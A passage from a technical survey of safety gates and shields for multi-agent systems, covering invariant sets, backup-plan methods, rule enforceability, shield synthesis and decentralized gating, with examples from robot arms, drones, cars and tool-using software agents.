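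When Mikołajczyk and colleagues widened the safety margin in a 50-drone swarm by raising the target distance from 70 to 90 cm, the share of drones that collided rose from 48 to 72 percent. The drones had to pass through an opening 2.31 metres wide, and the crowd in front of it had no room to spread out. The drones' safety program relaxes its constraints when it cannot meet them all, and it did so most where the crowd was densest. A strict gate would refuse to act there, which would probably cause a standstill. Compensating for the delay worked better than adding distance. When the drones estimated their neighbours' current positions from the last four broadcasts, collisions fell to 3 percent with a straight-line fit and to zero with a small neural network.

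### Time: acceptable steps into a dead end

Even with exact and current scores, a series of acceptable steps can lead to a state with no acceptable next step. Suppose C lifts a finished piece out of the fixture while the tray is full. The grip is firm and the way is clear, so all three arms score the action above θ. In the next joint action, which also passes, A puts a new housing into the empty fixture while C holds its piece. C then cannot put the piece on the tray or back in the fixture, and the air pressure that powers its gripper is dropping. Soon even holding position will score below θ, and refusing every proposal will not keep the piece from falling.

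The remedy is to keep the group inside an *invariant set*, a set of states in which every state has at least one acceptable joint action that leads to another state in the set. If the group starts in the set and the gate permits only actions that keep it there, an acceptable next step always exists. The fallback action must also keep the group in the set, since the arms carry it out after every refusal.

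For a small system, a program can find the largest such set by elimination. It starts with all states that have an acceptable joint action. It then deletes each state from which every acceptable action leads outside the remaining set, and repeats this until a round deletes nothing. In the cell, the first round would delete the state in which C is stuck. The next could delete an earlier state from which every acceptable action leads to that one. Realistic systems have far too many states for this method, so engineers look for a formula that describes a smaller invariant set.

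For the braking car from the first section, one such set is the states in which 2d − v² is zero or more. Under full braking, the distance d shrinks at the rate v and the speed v shrinks at the rate 1, so 2d − v² changes at the rate −2v + 2v, which is zero. A car that starts in this set and brakes fully therefore stays in it until it stops.

Zhu and colleagues start with a set of states known to be safe and expand it. They add a state if some action is likely enough to lead from it back into the set and the lower estimate of the resulting score reaches the threshold. An agent may then take only actions from which it can probably return to the set.

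### Committing only to plans with a backup

*Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) avoids calculating the whole set. Each agent always has a *committed* plan that is safe for all future time, and replaces it only with another such plan. The plan has a useful part, which heads for the agent's goal, and a backup part, which takes the agent to a place or path where it can remain safely. To update its plan, an agent proceeds as follows.

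1. It receives the committed plans of all the other agents.
2. It makes a new plan towards its goal for a limited period. This plan need not be safe.
3. For each moment in that period, it considers following the new plan until then and switching to a backup.
4. It checks each combination. The agent must avoid all obstacles, reach its backup in a finite time, and stay far enough from every other agent's committed plan for ever.
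5. It commits to the valid combination with the latest switch. If none is valid, it keeps its old plan.

The proof of safety is by induction. Every agent starts with a valid plan. When one agent updates, it either keeps a plan that was already compatible with all the others or adopts one that it has just checked against them, so all the plans remain compatible. An agent that keeps finding valid updates never has to use its backup.

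In Vielmetti and colleagues' application, aircraft fly in formation behind a leader whose safe path is known in advance. Each follower's backup is to join the leader's path, with enough space between the aircraft. In 100 simulated flights among obstacles, with one leader and two followers, the gatekeeper method had no collisions. A standard planner that looks a limited time ahead avoided collisions in 68 percent of the flights, and a method that corrects each command separately avoided them in 22 percent. The planner kept the formation more closely than the gatekeeper, with a mean error of 4.32 compared with 6.32.

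The proof assumes that messages arrive without delay and that no two agents update at the same time. Otherwise two agents could each check a new plan against the other's old one, and the new plans might conflict. The proof also assumes that the agents start with a valid set of plans. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) likewise states that its method keeps a single agent safe for all future time if the agent starts with a valid committed plan.

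In *R3R*, Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) tested a planner with no backup, a limited horizon and limited communication. It reached states from which no safe continuation existed, and with 16 agents and the shortest communication range, it stayed safe in only 37.5 percent of trials. Their own method had no safety violations in separate simulations with up to 128 agents. A valid backup guarantees that agents stay safe, but it doesn't guarantee that they make progress. In the largest of these simulations, some agents blocked one another and 3 percent failed to reach their goals.

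The three-arm cell can use the same idea. The designers can require each arm to score a joint action below θ unless the action leaves the arm somewhere safe to put whatever it is holding. When C lifts the finished piece with the tray full, it can still return the piece to the fixture. C therefore scores the next proposal, in which A fills the fixture, below θ, and the gate blocks it, so the fixture stays free for C.

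### Which rules can a gate enforce?

*What Can Be Enforced?* exactly defines soundness and transparency, the two standards that Cassar sets for an enforcer. Its main example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money under rules such as a daily cap for each recipient. The definitions apply to the sequence of actions that take effect. A sequence is *bad* once the agent has broken the rule in a way that no later action can repair, for example by transferring more than the cap.

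- A gate is *sound* if, whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never form a bad sequence.
- A gate is *transparent* if, whenever the agent's proposals comply with the rule, it lets every one of them through unchanged.

If the rule is that every dispatched joint action must have a utility of at least θ for each agent, a minimum-utility gate with exact scores is sound and transparent. A gate with margins for error and delay is also sound as long as the bounds hold, but it is not transparent, because it blocks some actions whose true utility is at least θ for every agent.

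The paper's main possibility result identifies the rules that a gate can enforce both soundly and transparently. Every violation must become definite at some action, and the gate must be able to determine, from its record and the facts available to it, whether the next action would make a violation definite. If both conditions hold, the gate blocks any action that would do so. For a minimum-utility gate, the second condition means that the state s must include any relevant history. For example, a local utility cannot enforce a daily cap unless the state contains the day's total so far.

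Some reasonable rules fail the first condition. One example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, a transparent gate has to allow it, because the agent may still comply by confirming it later. But if the confirmation never comes, the agent has broken the rule and the gate cannot take the payment back, so no gate can be both sound and transparent for this rule. A mechanism that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce it. Similarly, no gate can ensure that B eventually drives screws into every housing that A puts down, since a gate cannot make B act. But it can stop A from putting down a second housing until B has finished the first.

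A designer might want a program that tells whether a set of rules ever forbids anything, since a set that never does is probably a mistake. The paper also proves that no program can do this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. A program can do it for a restricted language in which counters only go up and rules compare each counter with a fixed limit. This language can still express spending caps and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

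Other rules depend on a judgement, such as whether an email contains personal data. If a fallible program makes that judgement, the gate can offer only a statistical guarantee, and a small sample can make the guarantee useless. In the paper's test of 23 language models as judges, every model's calibrated threshold blocked everything when the permitted risk was 5 percent. The test contained only 35 violations, and the half or so available for calibration were too few for the method to certify a risk that low.

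A designer cannot always predict a gate's performance from records of the agent working without one. After a refusal, the agent may stop or may try something else that breaks the rules. The paper constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate but respond differently to a refusal, so no analysis of ungated records can distinguish them. This difference also appeared in 389 pairs of runs with and without a gate, where 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it.

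### Harm that no score covers

The check takes the minimum utility over the agents in the group, so passing it guarantees nothing for anyone else. A worker who reaches into the cell has no local utility. If the arms' utilities measure only damage to the arms and their pieces, a joint action that hits the worker's hand could pass with high scores from all three arms.

Designers can account for an outsider by making people's safety part of every arm's utility or by including another score in the minimum, such as one from a camera that detects people. The mobile-robot gate that stopped at the staircase does something similar. In another test, with a pedestrian less than a metre away, it classed 68.5 percent of decision cycles as unsafe. Such checks protect only people the sensors detect, and only from the kinds of harm the designers included.

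Software agents can affect many more people, and written rules are one way to list the harms that matter. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that translates an organisation's written policy into automatic checks on an agent's tool calls. In tests, the translated rules blocked 228 of the 234 calls they should have blocked under an airline's policy, and 153 of 190 under a retailer's. If the translation misses a clause, the gate does not enforce it, and nothing in the gate's operation reveals the omission. The checks apply only to tool calls, so an agent that gives a customer harmful advice in plain text never triggers them.

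## How do shields correct unsafe joint actions?

A shield replaces the unsafe part of a joint action and lets the rest go ahead, so it needs a safe alternative for every situation. A program normally works out these alternatives before the agents start, in a step called *shield synthesis*.

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, illustrate shields with the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The program controlling the lights may be too complex to verify, but it has to obey three rules. It must never show green to both roads, it must show red to both when an emergency vehicle approaches, and it must show red to both before green passes from one road to the other. The third rule depends on what the lights showed last, so the shield needs a memory. An *automaton*, a diagram of states joined by arrows, provides one. Here it has a state for green on the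 highway, one for green on the farm road and one for red on both. Each arrow is a permitted change, and any other change leads to an error state.

The lights must always show a signal, so this shield cannot respond to an error by halting. It could satisfy all three rules by keeping both roads red forever, but then no traffic would cross. Bloem and colleagues therefore require the shield to change the controller's output only when necessary, and as little as possible.

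### From a model and a rule to a shield

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' *central shield* checks the joint actions of a whole group of learning agents. They build it in four steps.

1. *Model the environment.* Engineers describe in an automaton how joint actions change the situation. The model can be coarse: for a search-and-rescue team, low-resolution satellite images might be enough. The agents still have to learn the details that the model leaves out.
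2. *State the rule.* The engineers write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "two agents are never on the same square". A program turns it into another automaton.
3. *Combine the automata into a game.* Each state of the game pairs a state of the model with a state of the rule. The environment chooses what the agents observe, and the agents answer with a joint action. The agents win if the game never enters an unsafe state.
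4. *Solve the game.* A program finds the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agents can stay safe for ever, whatever the environment does. It is an invariant set, calculated against an opponent.

At run time, the shield looks up the state that the proposed joint action would lead to. If that state is in the winning region, the shield allows the action unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes a joint action that leads into the region.

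In the two-agent grid from the first section, blue stands on square 3 of a row of six and orange on square 4. The model tracks only the distance d, which is blue's position minus orange's, here −1. Three of the nine joint actions are unsafe. With blue's action written first, (stay, left) and (right, stay) put both agents on the same square, and (right, left) makes them swap places, so they would collide on the way. The rule has to forbid the swap explicitly because the agents end up on different squares, so checking only their final positions would miss the collision.

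Suppose the agents propose (stay, left). The distance would become zero, which is outside the winning region. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' shield therefore sends (stay, stay) instead, and the distance remains −1. The shield also gives the orange agent a penalty of 1 so that the agent can learn to stop proposing the move.

A shield's guarantee depends on its model of the environment. In the single-agent method of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the agent is counted as winning the game once the environment does something the model rules out, so the shield guarantees nothing from then on. The grid model assumes that an agent that tries to stay in place does so. If blue is on square 2 and orange moves from 4 to 3, the shield allows the move, but they collide if blue then slips one square to the right.

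### Whose action should change?

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues ask for *minimal interference*, meaning that the shield should correct only unsafe joint actions and, when it does, change as few agents' actions as possible.

Under the definition in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026), a minimally interfering shield may replace an action only when taking it would make safety impossible to guarantee. An action can therefore be unsafe even if nothing bad happens at the next step. For example, the braking car from the first section reaches the point where its safety can no longer be guaranteed before it hits the wall.

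Minimizing the number of agents whose actions change does not always determine whose action to change. In the grid, a shield can correct (stay, left) by changing only orange's action, either to (stay, stay) or to (stay, right), which sends orange back. It can also change only blue's action, to (left, left), which moves blue out of the way.

In *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems*, Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues (2019) let the designer assign a penalty to each correction. The penalty is zero if the shield changes nothing and positive otherwise. It can be 1 for any correction, or 1 for each agent whose action changes. The designer can also set higher penalties for some agents than for others. In a simulated warehouse with three drones, Bharadwaj and colleagues set a higher penalty for the orange drone so that the shield would redirect the other two where it could.

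Their shield minimises the total penalty over a *deviation period*, which lasts from the first correction until the shield can again pass the agents' proposal unchanged. Suppose that A and B in the three-arm cell both want the centre, and that the arm that waits keeps proposing to enter. A needs the centre for four steps and B for two. The penalty per step is 3 for holding A back and 2 for holding B back. If B waits, the total is 4 × 2 = 8. If A waits, it is 2 × 3 = 6. The shield therefore holds A back, even though A's penalty per step is higher.

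The worst-case total could grow without limit if the agents kept making unsafe proposals forever, so the designer assumes they make at most b in a row. A larger b makes the shield more robust but also makes the game larger.

A test with two agents and one charging station shows a similar result. No agent may enter the station in the step after the other has left, and correcting agent 1 carries a higher penalty than correcting agent 2. The shield first holds agent 2 back to prevent a collision at the station. In the next step it forces agent 1 out and makes agent 2 wait once more. It probably overrides agent 1 despite the higher penalty because it would otherwise have to keep blocking agent 2 and incur a penalty at every step.

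Penalties can also put the whole burden on one agent. If holding arm B always carries the lowest penalty, B always waits. Bharadwaj and colleagues define a *fair* shield to prevent this. If there are infinitely many occasions when correcting either B or another arm would be enough, a fair shield must leave B uncorrected on infinitely many of them. This prevents the shield from choosing B every time forever, but it doesn't limit consecutive corrections, so B could still be held a thousand times in a row.

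### Why central shields stay small

The time to solve the game grows roughly in proportion to the number of states and moves, and each extra agent multiplies both. On a map with 100 squares and five actions per agent, two agents have 10,000 pairs of positions and 25 joint actions, or 250,000 combinations. Every further agent multiplies this by 500, so four agents have 62.5 billion. A coarser model reduces the number of states, but the growth is still exponential in the number of agents. For example, tracking the signed distance between two agents in a row of six squares takes 11 values, whereas tracking both positions takes 36.

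In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiments, the game for the two agents and the charging station had 3,456 reachable states with b = 5, and synthesis took 18 minutes. The game for the three warehouse drones had about 750,000 reachable states, and synthesis took 3.7 hours, though the drones also had more rules to follow.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to compute a central shield for a line of three cars, two of which the shield would control. They stopped after 12 hours, with less than 3 percent of the computation done. When they cut the largest permitted gap between cars from 200 metres to 50, computing the central shield took 78 minutes, while computing a separate shield for each car to run on its own took three seconds in total.

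### Factored shields

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided the map into regions, each with a *factored shield* that checks only the agents inside it. A shield's size depends on its region and on how many agents it admits at once, not on the total number of agents. For example, a shield that covers nine squares and admits two agents has to handle 100 pairs of positions (ten per agent, counting "outside"), however large the map is.

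An agent changes shields when it crosses from one shield's area into another's. Suppose one shield covers squares 1 to 3 of the row and another covers squares 4 to 6. When orange tries to move from square 4 to square 3, it requests to leave the right-hand shield and join the left-hand one. If blue is staying on square 3, the left-hand shield refuses the request. The right-hand shield may already have approved the departure, so a coordination step compares the two decisions. Orange moves only if both shields agree, and otherwise stays on square 4.

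Because orange might not leave square 4, the right-hand shield cannot let another agent onto that square until orange has gone. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) point out in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this slows agents down. If a green agent follows orange from square 5 and the way ahead is clear, both could safely move at once. But the right-hand shield has no information about whether the other shield will admit orange, so green has to wait a step.

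Brorholt and colleagues further object that the division into regions saves little if many agents interact, because a region that has to admit many agents needs a large shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also chose the regions by hand.

### The 2021 experiments

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both kinds of shield on six small benchmarks. Four were grid maps, each with two agents that had to reach their targets without colliding. The agents trained with CQ-learning, an algorithm in which agents consider each other only where conflicts arise. An agent earned 100 points for reaching its target and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent.

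The table gives averages over ten runs, measured after 1,000 rounds of training. Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions.

| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

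The central shield raised the reward on three maps, perhaps because blocking unsafe actions made learning more stable, and lowered it slightly on the fourth. Factored shields never did better than the central one, and they did much worse on the MIT map. A shield was not always necessary. On the MIT map, agents using independent Q-learning, a simpler algorithm, had no collisions without one and earned a reward of 77.3.

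ElSayed-Aly and colleagues found that heavier collision penalties did not replace a shield. Under these penalties, agents using independent Q-learning still collided and took longer to reach their targets. On the MIT and SUNY maps, some learned to stop pursuing their targets.

The other two benchmarks had four agents each, too many for a central shield. The agents learned using MADDPG, a deep-learning algorithm in which each agent models the others' behaviour. Over 20,000 rounds of training without shields, they collided about 207 times in one benchmark and 14,419 times in the other. With factored shields they never collided, but in the benchmark with 14,419 collisions they earned lower rewards than the unshielded agents.

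Every shield in these tests took less than two minutes to compute, but the central shields were only for two agents because synthesis failed on the grid maps with more than two.

### Shields that merge and split

Later work has mostly tried to overcome that limit. Xiao and colleagues' *dynamic shields* are assigned to agents rather than to parts of the map. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next k steps. When agents come close, their shields merge into one that checks their joint actions, and when they move apart, the merged shield splits again. A merged shield covers both orange and green, so it can determine that square 4 will be free and let green follow without waiting.

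On grid maps with four agents, factored and dynamic shields both prevented every collision, but agents with dynamic shields reached their targets in fewer steps. Xiao and colleagues also tested groups of 4, 8 and 12 agents in an unbounded space, which fixed regions cannot cover. No agents with dynamic shields collided, while groups of 12 that used MADDPG with penalties alone averaged 38 collisions on one task and 44 on the other.

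If all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single central shield, which has the same difficulty as before. Brorholt and colleagues object, more seriously, that looking k steps ahead does not guarantee permanent safety. Xiao and colleagues argue that it does, because a program recomputes each shield before its agents leave the states it covers. But recomputing doesn't help if the previous shield has already let an agent into a state with no way out. For example, the vehicle from the first section is 10 units from a wall and moving at speed 4. If it keeps its speed for one unit of time and then brakes for another, it is still 2.5 units from the wall, so a shield that looks two steps ahead would let it keep going. Yet after the first step it can no longer stop in time. To prevent this, the shield would have to look ahead, at every step, for at least as long as the vehicle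 takes to stop.

Xiao and colleagues also replaced the hand-made model with one that a neural network learned from experience. The share of steps without a collision stayed above 90 percent with both 4 and 8 agents. This was better than using penalties, but the shield no longer guaranteed that agents would avoid collisions. Other recent work, such as Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli's *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives each agent its own shield and uses no central control at run time.

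### Yes-or-no tests and graded scores

A joint action either passes or fails a central shield's test. If the rule forbids contact between the arms, a clearance of 1 cm passes just as 30 cm does. Local utilities can score these clearances differently, so the designer of a minimum-utility gate can require more clearance by raising θ. The designer of a shield has to write the margin into the rule, for instance by forbidding clearances below 5 cm, and then synthesize the shield again.

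Yes-or-no tests are also awkward when some risk is unavoidable. A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a bad state, however small the probability. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this may rule out most actions. Some shields instead block an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set factor, but two actions that each pass this test can together exceed the overall risk limit.

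Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both keep the overall risk within a limit and leave every compliant plan unchanged. Suppose the next housing in the cell is equally likely to be steel or plastic. For each material, the arms have a slow method that never fails and a fast one that always breaks the housing, and the rule permits a 50 percent risk of breakage. A plan to use the fast method only for steel complies, as does a plan to use it only for plastic. A shield that leaves both plans unchanged has to permit the fast method for both materials, so it also permits a plan that always uses the fast method and breaks every housing. The shield cannot distinguish these plans because it observes only what the arms do with the housing that arrives.

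Graded scores do not solve this problem. If a local utility is a probability of success, the threshold θ limits the risk of each joint action, but the overall risk depends on what the agents do in every situation they might meet. A gate can limit the overall risk by dividing the permitted amount among the steps in advance, but it then rejects some plans that would have stayed within the overall limit.

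Gates and shields also differ in what happens after an unsafe proposal. A gate leaves the agents with the fallback action, which the designers have examined in advance. A shield can make an agent take an action it never proposed, and that action is safe only in the ways the rule specifies. For example, a shield that forces a drone out of a charging station could leave it with a flat battery. Bharadwaj and colleagues' warehouse rule covers this case because it also forbids drones to run out of power away from the station.

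A coordinator could combine the two approaches by using "every local utility is at least θ" as the shield's rule. If the shield refuses a joint action, the coordinator would change one agent's action at a time and ask for new scores. With ten agents and three options each, there are 20 changes to try, compared with 59,048 alternative joint actions. The search fails when a proposal can be made safe only by changing two or more agents' actions. It also doesn't use a winning region, so the local utilities themselves have to rule out actions that lead to a dead end.

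## Can agents gate themselves without a coordinator?

In a minimum-utility gate, a coordinator gives all the agents the same joint action to score and takes the lowest score. Two cars that meet on a road have no shared computer to act as coordinator, and a robot team that relies on one stops when that computer fails. Agents can do both jobs themselves, but they must either exchange messages or give up some safe joint actions.

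### Two reasonable choices that collide

*Automatic Generation of Communication Requirements for Enforcing Multi-Agent Safety* (Kim, Arcak and colleagues, 2018) describes two self-driving cars heading towards each other in the same lane. Each can stay in its lane or change to the other one. They pass safely if exactly one car changes lanes, but collide if both change or both stay.

Let C be the set of safe joint actions. A car's options are the actions that it takes in at least one member of C, which for both cars are "stay" and "change". IND_C is the set of all combinations of these options:

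C = {(stay, change), (change, stay)}

IND_C = {(stay, stay), (stay, change), (change, stay), (change, change)}

IND_C contains every outcome that can occur when each car picks a reasonable action without consulting the other, and half of these outcomes are collisions. Kim and colleagues point out that neither car would be solely to blame for such a collision, because each car's action was safe as long as the other responded correctly.

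The joint actions form a grid, with one car's actions as the rows and the other's as the columns. When agents choose separately, they can produce every combination of the permitted rows and columns, and these combinations form a block. IND_C is the smallest block that contains all of C, and it may also contain collisions. To choose separately and safely, the agents need a block entirely inside C. In the lane-change example, the largest such block is a single joint action, so the cars must settle in advance which of them will change lanes and give up one of their two safe joint actions.

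### When do agents have to communicate?

Cars that are far apart don't need to agree on anything yet. For each state, Kim and colleagues calculate how long a group can safely go without communicating. Their method determines when the agents must communicate but doesn't specify the content of their messages. It assumes that connected agents can agree on a joint action in C within one time step.

1. Find the set K of states from which the group stays safe for ever as long as it coordinates.
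2. Keep the states in K from which every combination in IND_C leads back into K. From these states, the group can safely go one step without communicating.
3. Repeat, each time keeping only the states from which every combination leads into the set from the previous round. After k rounds, the remaining states allow k steps without communication.

If a radio link takes up to D steps to set up, the agents must start connecting while they are still in the set for D steps. They can also use the results to schedule contact. Each agent looks up the number of safe steps for the current state, counts down, and contacts the others at zero. The countdowns agree because all the agents observe the same state and use the same table.

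In one test, two agents controlled the horizontal and vertical position of a point that had to stay inside a circle of radius 0.8. Each coordinate could change by at most 1 per unit of time. The method calculated that agents starting at the centre could safely go 0.29 units of time without coordinating. The true figure is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. The method underestimated it because it replaced continuous positions with a grid, but this error did not make the method unsafe.

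Agents that are already connected, such as a platoon of cars, can count as one agent in this calculation. But every agent must observe the full state even when no agents are communicating, and, as in central shield synthesis, the program needs a finite model of the states and actions.

### Passing scores between neighbours

Agents that can exchange messages can find the lowest utility themselves. *Adaptive Algorithms for Coverage Control and Space Partitioning in Mobile Robotic Networks* (2010) describes a standard method, the FloodMin algorithm. Each robot stores the lowest number it has seen, starting with its own. In every round, it sends this number to its neighbours and replaces it if a lower one arrives. The algorithm runs for as many rounds as the network's diameter, the number of links between the two robots that are furthest apart.

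Suppose four robots stand in a row and each can reach only the robots next to it. The diameter is 3, and the table shows the number each robot stores.

| After round | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.60, robot 1 would wrongly start the joint action if it stopped after two rounds. The robots therefore need to know either the diameter or the number of robots, since running as many rounds as there are robots is always enough. At the end, a robot whose own score equals the stored minimum can tell that it had the lowest score and log the reason for the refusal.

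The method requires a connected network with two-way links. The robots must also work in step unless their messages include round numbers. Every robot then reaches the same decision as a coordinator would, so the group can still take every joint action that the central gate would have allowed.

Gating without a coordinator takes time. Ten rounds of 20 milliseconds each would take 0.2 seconds, and in the earlier example, measurements that old required an extra margin of 0.10 in utility.

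The robots also have to score the same proposal. They can choose one by the same method, using the maximum instead of the minimum. *Decentralized Bi-Level Optimization for Cooperative Orbital Transportation of a Rigid Payload* (Sikka, Ravuri and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated spacecraft that push a large object through orbit together. Each spacecraft searches for a plan for the whole group. The spacecraft then compare their plans' scores with their neighbours until all of them know which plan is best, and the spacecraft that found it broadcasts it. Depending on the computing time, this search succeeded in 77.6 to 79.8 percent of scenarios, compared with 77.0 to 79.2 percent for a search on one computer. The simulation ran the spacecraft's searches one after another, so it did not test the exchange over real radio links.

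Crashes are a more serious problem. Suppose robot 3 crashes after the first round. Robots 1 and 2 never receive the 0.20, so they start, while robot 4 refuses. The robots can guard against this by sending a list of individual scores instead of a single minimum, and refusing to start if any score is missing. But if a robot crashes halfway through sending its list, one robot could still end up with every score while another is missing some.

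*Crash-Tolerant Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2014) gives an algorithm that lets the surviving agents agree on a yes-or-no answer despite up to f crashes, if the network has enough alternative routes. The algorithm has 2f + 2 phases, which alternate between spreading the maximum value and spreading the minimum. Each phase takes d steps, where d is a version of the network's diameter that allows for crashes. With f = 1 and d = 3, the algorithm takes 12 steps.

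A gate cannot simply use this algorithm on the agents' votes. The first phase spreads the maximum, so if 1 means yes and 0 means no, a single yes turns every no into a yes. The algorithm guarantees that the robots agree, but it doesn't let one robot's no block the action. The designer can solve this by letting a robot vote yes only if it holds every robot's score and all of them reach θ. The result is always a vote that some robot cast, so the group can then never agree on yes when one score is too low.

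### Assuming the worst of the others

Agents that have no time to discuss each action can restrict themselves to actions that are safe whatever the others do, but this can be very restrictive. Suppose arms A and B can each enter the centre of the table or hold position. Three of the four joint actions are safe, since only entering together causes a collision. But neither arm can enter safely unless the other holds, so both always hold, and the group loses the two safe joint actions that get any work done. The two cars have no permitted action at all, because neither "stay" nor "change" is safe against both of the other car's options.

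*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (Lederer, Noorani and Krause, 2025) adds a second rule for such cases. The agents have a joint policy that is safe with some margin, and each agent knows its own part of it. At every step, each agent does the following.

1. It looks for actions that keep the group's predicted safety score high enough even if the others choose the worst possible actions. If there are any, it takes the one closest to what it wanted to do.
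2. If there are none, it stays close to its part of the safe policy. Each of the M agents may use up 1/M of the margin.

No agent needs to know which rule the others are following. If at least one agent finds an action under the first rule, that action keeps the group safe for that step whatever the others do. If no agent finds one, they all follow the second rule, and their combined deviations stay within the margin.

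The safe policy for the two cars could be that the eastbound car always changes lanes. A car can't deviate slightly from a choice between two lanes, so both cars would follow this convention exactly.

The guarantee is a probability, because the agents have only a statistical model of how the system moves. If the group starts in a safe state, the chance that it becomes unsafe within K steps is at most

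1 − (1 − e^(−βε))^K

where β sets how strongly the agents avoid risk and ε is the surplus they require in the safety score at each step. Over 100 steps, the limit is below 0.5 percent if βε is 10, but about 49 percent if βε is 5. Lederer and colleagues set ε to zero in their experiments. The limit for more than one step is then 100 percent, so the theorem guarantees nothing there and the results have to stand on their own.

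In the first experiment, two agents pulled a mass on springs towards position 1.75 without letting anything pass position 2. The filter slowed the agents down and usually kept them within the limit, which they often overshot without it. The first rule nearly always had a solution, except when an agent came close to the limit. Rewards and violations closely matched those of a central filter, which suggests that the agents lost little by deciding separately.

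The second experiment, in which agents had to stay 0.2 apart, was harder. Violations increased with the number of agents, and with four agents, stronger risk avoidance also made them follow their targets less accurately. Lederer and colleagues expect their method to suit only small groups, since every agent needs the full state and the search for the worst case quickly becomes more complex.

Power grids are often too large for every station to know the full state. *Local Safety Filters for Networked Systems via Two-Time-Scale Design* (Dall'Anese, 2026) covers systems like this, where each station has its own safety limit but the rest of the network affects its state. Each station measures how fast its state is changing and subtracts the effect of its own correction. The remainder is the combined effect of the network and any outside disturbance, so the station doesn't need a model of either.

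If these measurements are exact, the local filter gets closer to the central one as it reacts faster. Measurement errors leave a difference between the two that faster reactions can't remove. Dall'Anese calculates a limit on how far the system can stray from the path it would follow under the central filter, but notes that the local filter does not guarantee safety in general.

### Dividing a central shield in advance

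If engineers already have a central shield, they can split it into one shield per agent before the agents start. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for this. The agents then need no messages at all while they work, but the individual shields have to meet two conditions:

- Every combination of individually permitted actions must be safe. In other words, the permitted joint actions must form a block inside C.
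- Each shield must be able to update its own memory without observing the other agents' actions. This can fail if, for example, water flows only some of the time through an open valve. An agent that sees no flow then can't tell whether another agent has closed the valve.

For each situation that the central shield covers, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action and puts each agent's part on that agent's list. It then tries adding other actions to the lists one at a time, keeping each only if every new combination is safe and all the shields can still update their memories correctly.

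In the earlier grid example, blue stands directly to the left of orange, and six of the nine joint actions are safe. Suppose the algorithm starts with (stay, stay). It can add "left" to blue's list but not "right", because blue would run into orange if orange stayed. Likewise, it can add "right" to orange's list but not "left". Blue may now stay or move left, and orange may stay or move right. These lists allow four of the six safe joint actions. They exclude (left, left) and (right, right), in which one agent follows the other.

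If the algorithm starts with (left, left) instead, it can't add anything to blue's list, but orange may do anything. Only three safe joint actions remain. Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving one agent the right of way. Since the starting action and the order of additions are arbitrary, an unlucky choice can make the shields needlessly strict.

In the tests with two agents and 25 joint actions, the central shield for a set of grid maps allowed an average of 23.30 joint actions per situation. The individual shields kept 22.07 of them, a loss of about 5 percent. In a second test, where agents had momentum and couldn't stop at once, the central shield allowed 21.67 and the individual shields kept 20.81, a loss of about 4 percent. These averages include many situations in which the agents are far apart and nothing is lost. Most of the loss occurs when the agents are close together, so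 it would probably be larger in a crowded workspace.

Agents with either kind of shield never broke the safety rule. On the grid maps, neither kind consistently led to higher rewards, though agents with individual shields did worse on some maps. With random starting positions on the Pentagon map, for example, they earned 80.3, compared with 88.4 for agents with the central shield. In the momentum test, when agents could see only their relative positions, those with individual shields earned more (82.8 against 70.9 from fixed starting positions). In 100 runs of that test, agents without shields broke the rule about 34 times from fixed starting positions and about 116 times from random ones.

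The algorithm doesn't make large groups easier to handle, because it has to start from a central shield. The grid shield had 71,130 states before simplification and took about five minutes to compute, while splitting it took less than 30 seconds. Any mistakes in the model also carry over to the individual shields. Melcer and colleagues report writing several versions with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate ones.

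### Relying on promises

Engineers can avoid computing a central shield if each agent's shield may rely on promises about the others. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning.

Brorholt and colleagues show why such promises can be necessary. In their line of cars, each car must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the one in front. No individual shield can guarantee this for a car in the middle, because the car behind might hit it and bring both to a standstill. It could then not avoid the car in front if that car reversed. Human drivers handle this by trusting the driver behind them to brake.

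In a line of cars, the last car's shield is built without any assumptions. The next car's shield is built on the assumption that the last car will not hit it, and so on up the line. If a shield exists for every car under these assumptions, and the shields never contradict one another, the whole line is safe without any communication.

The order matters because circular promises can fail. Suppose A's shield lets A enter the centre assuming B will keep out, and B's shield lets B enter assuming A will keep out. Each shield is correct under its own assumption, but both arms can enter and collide.

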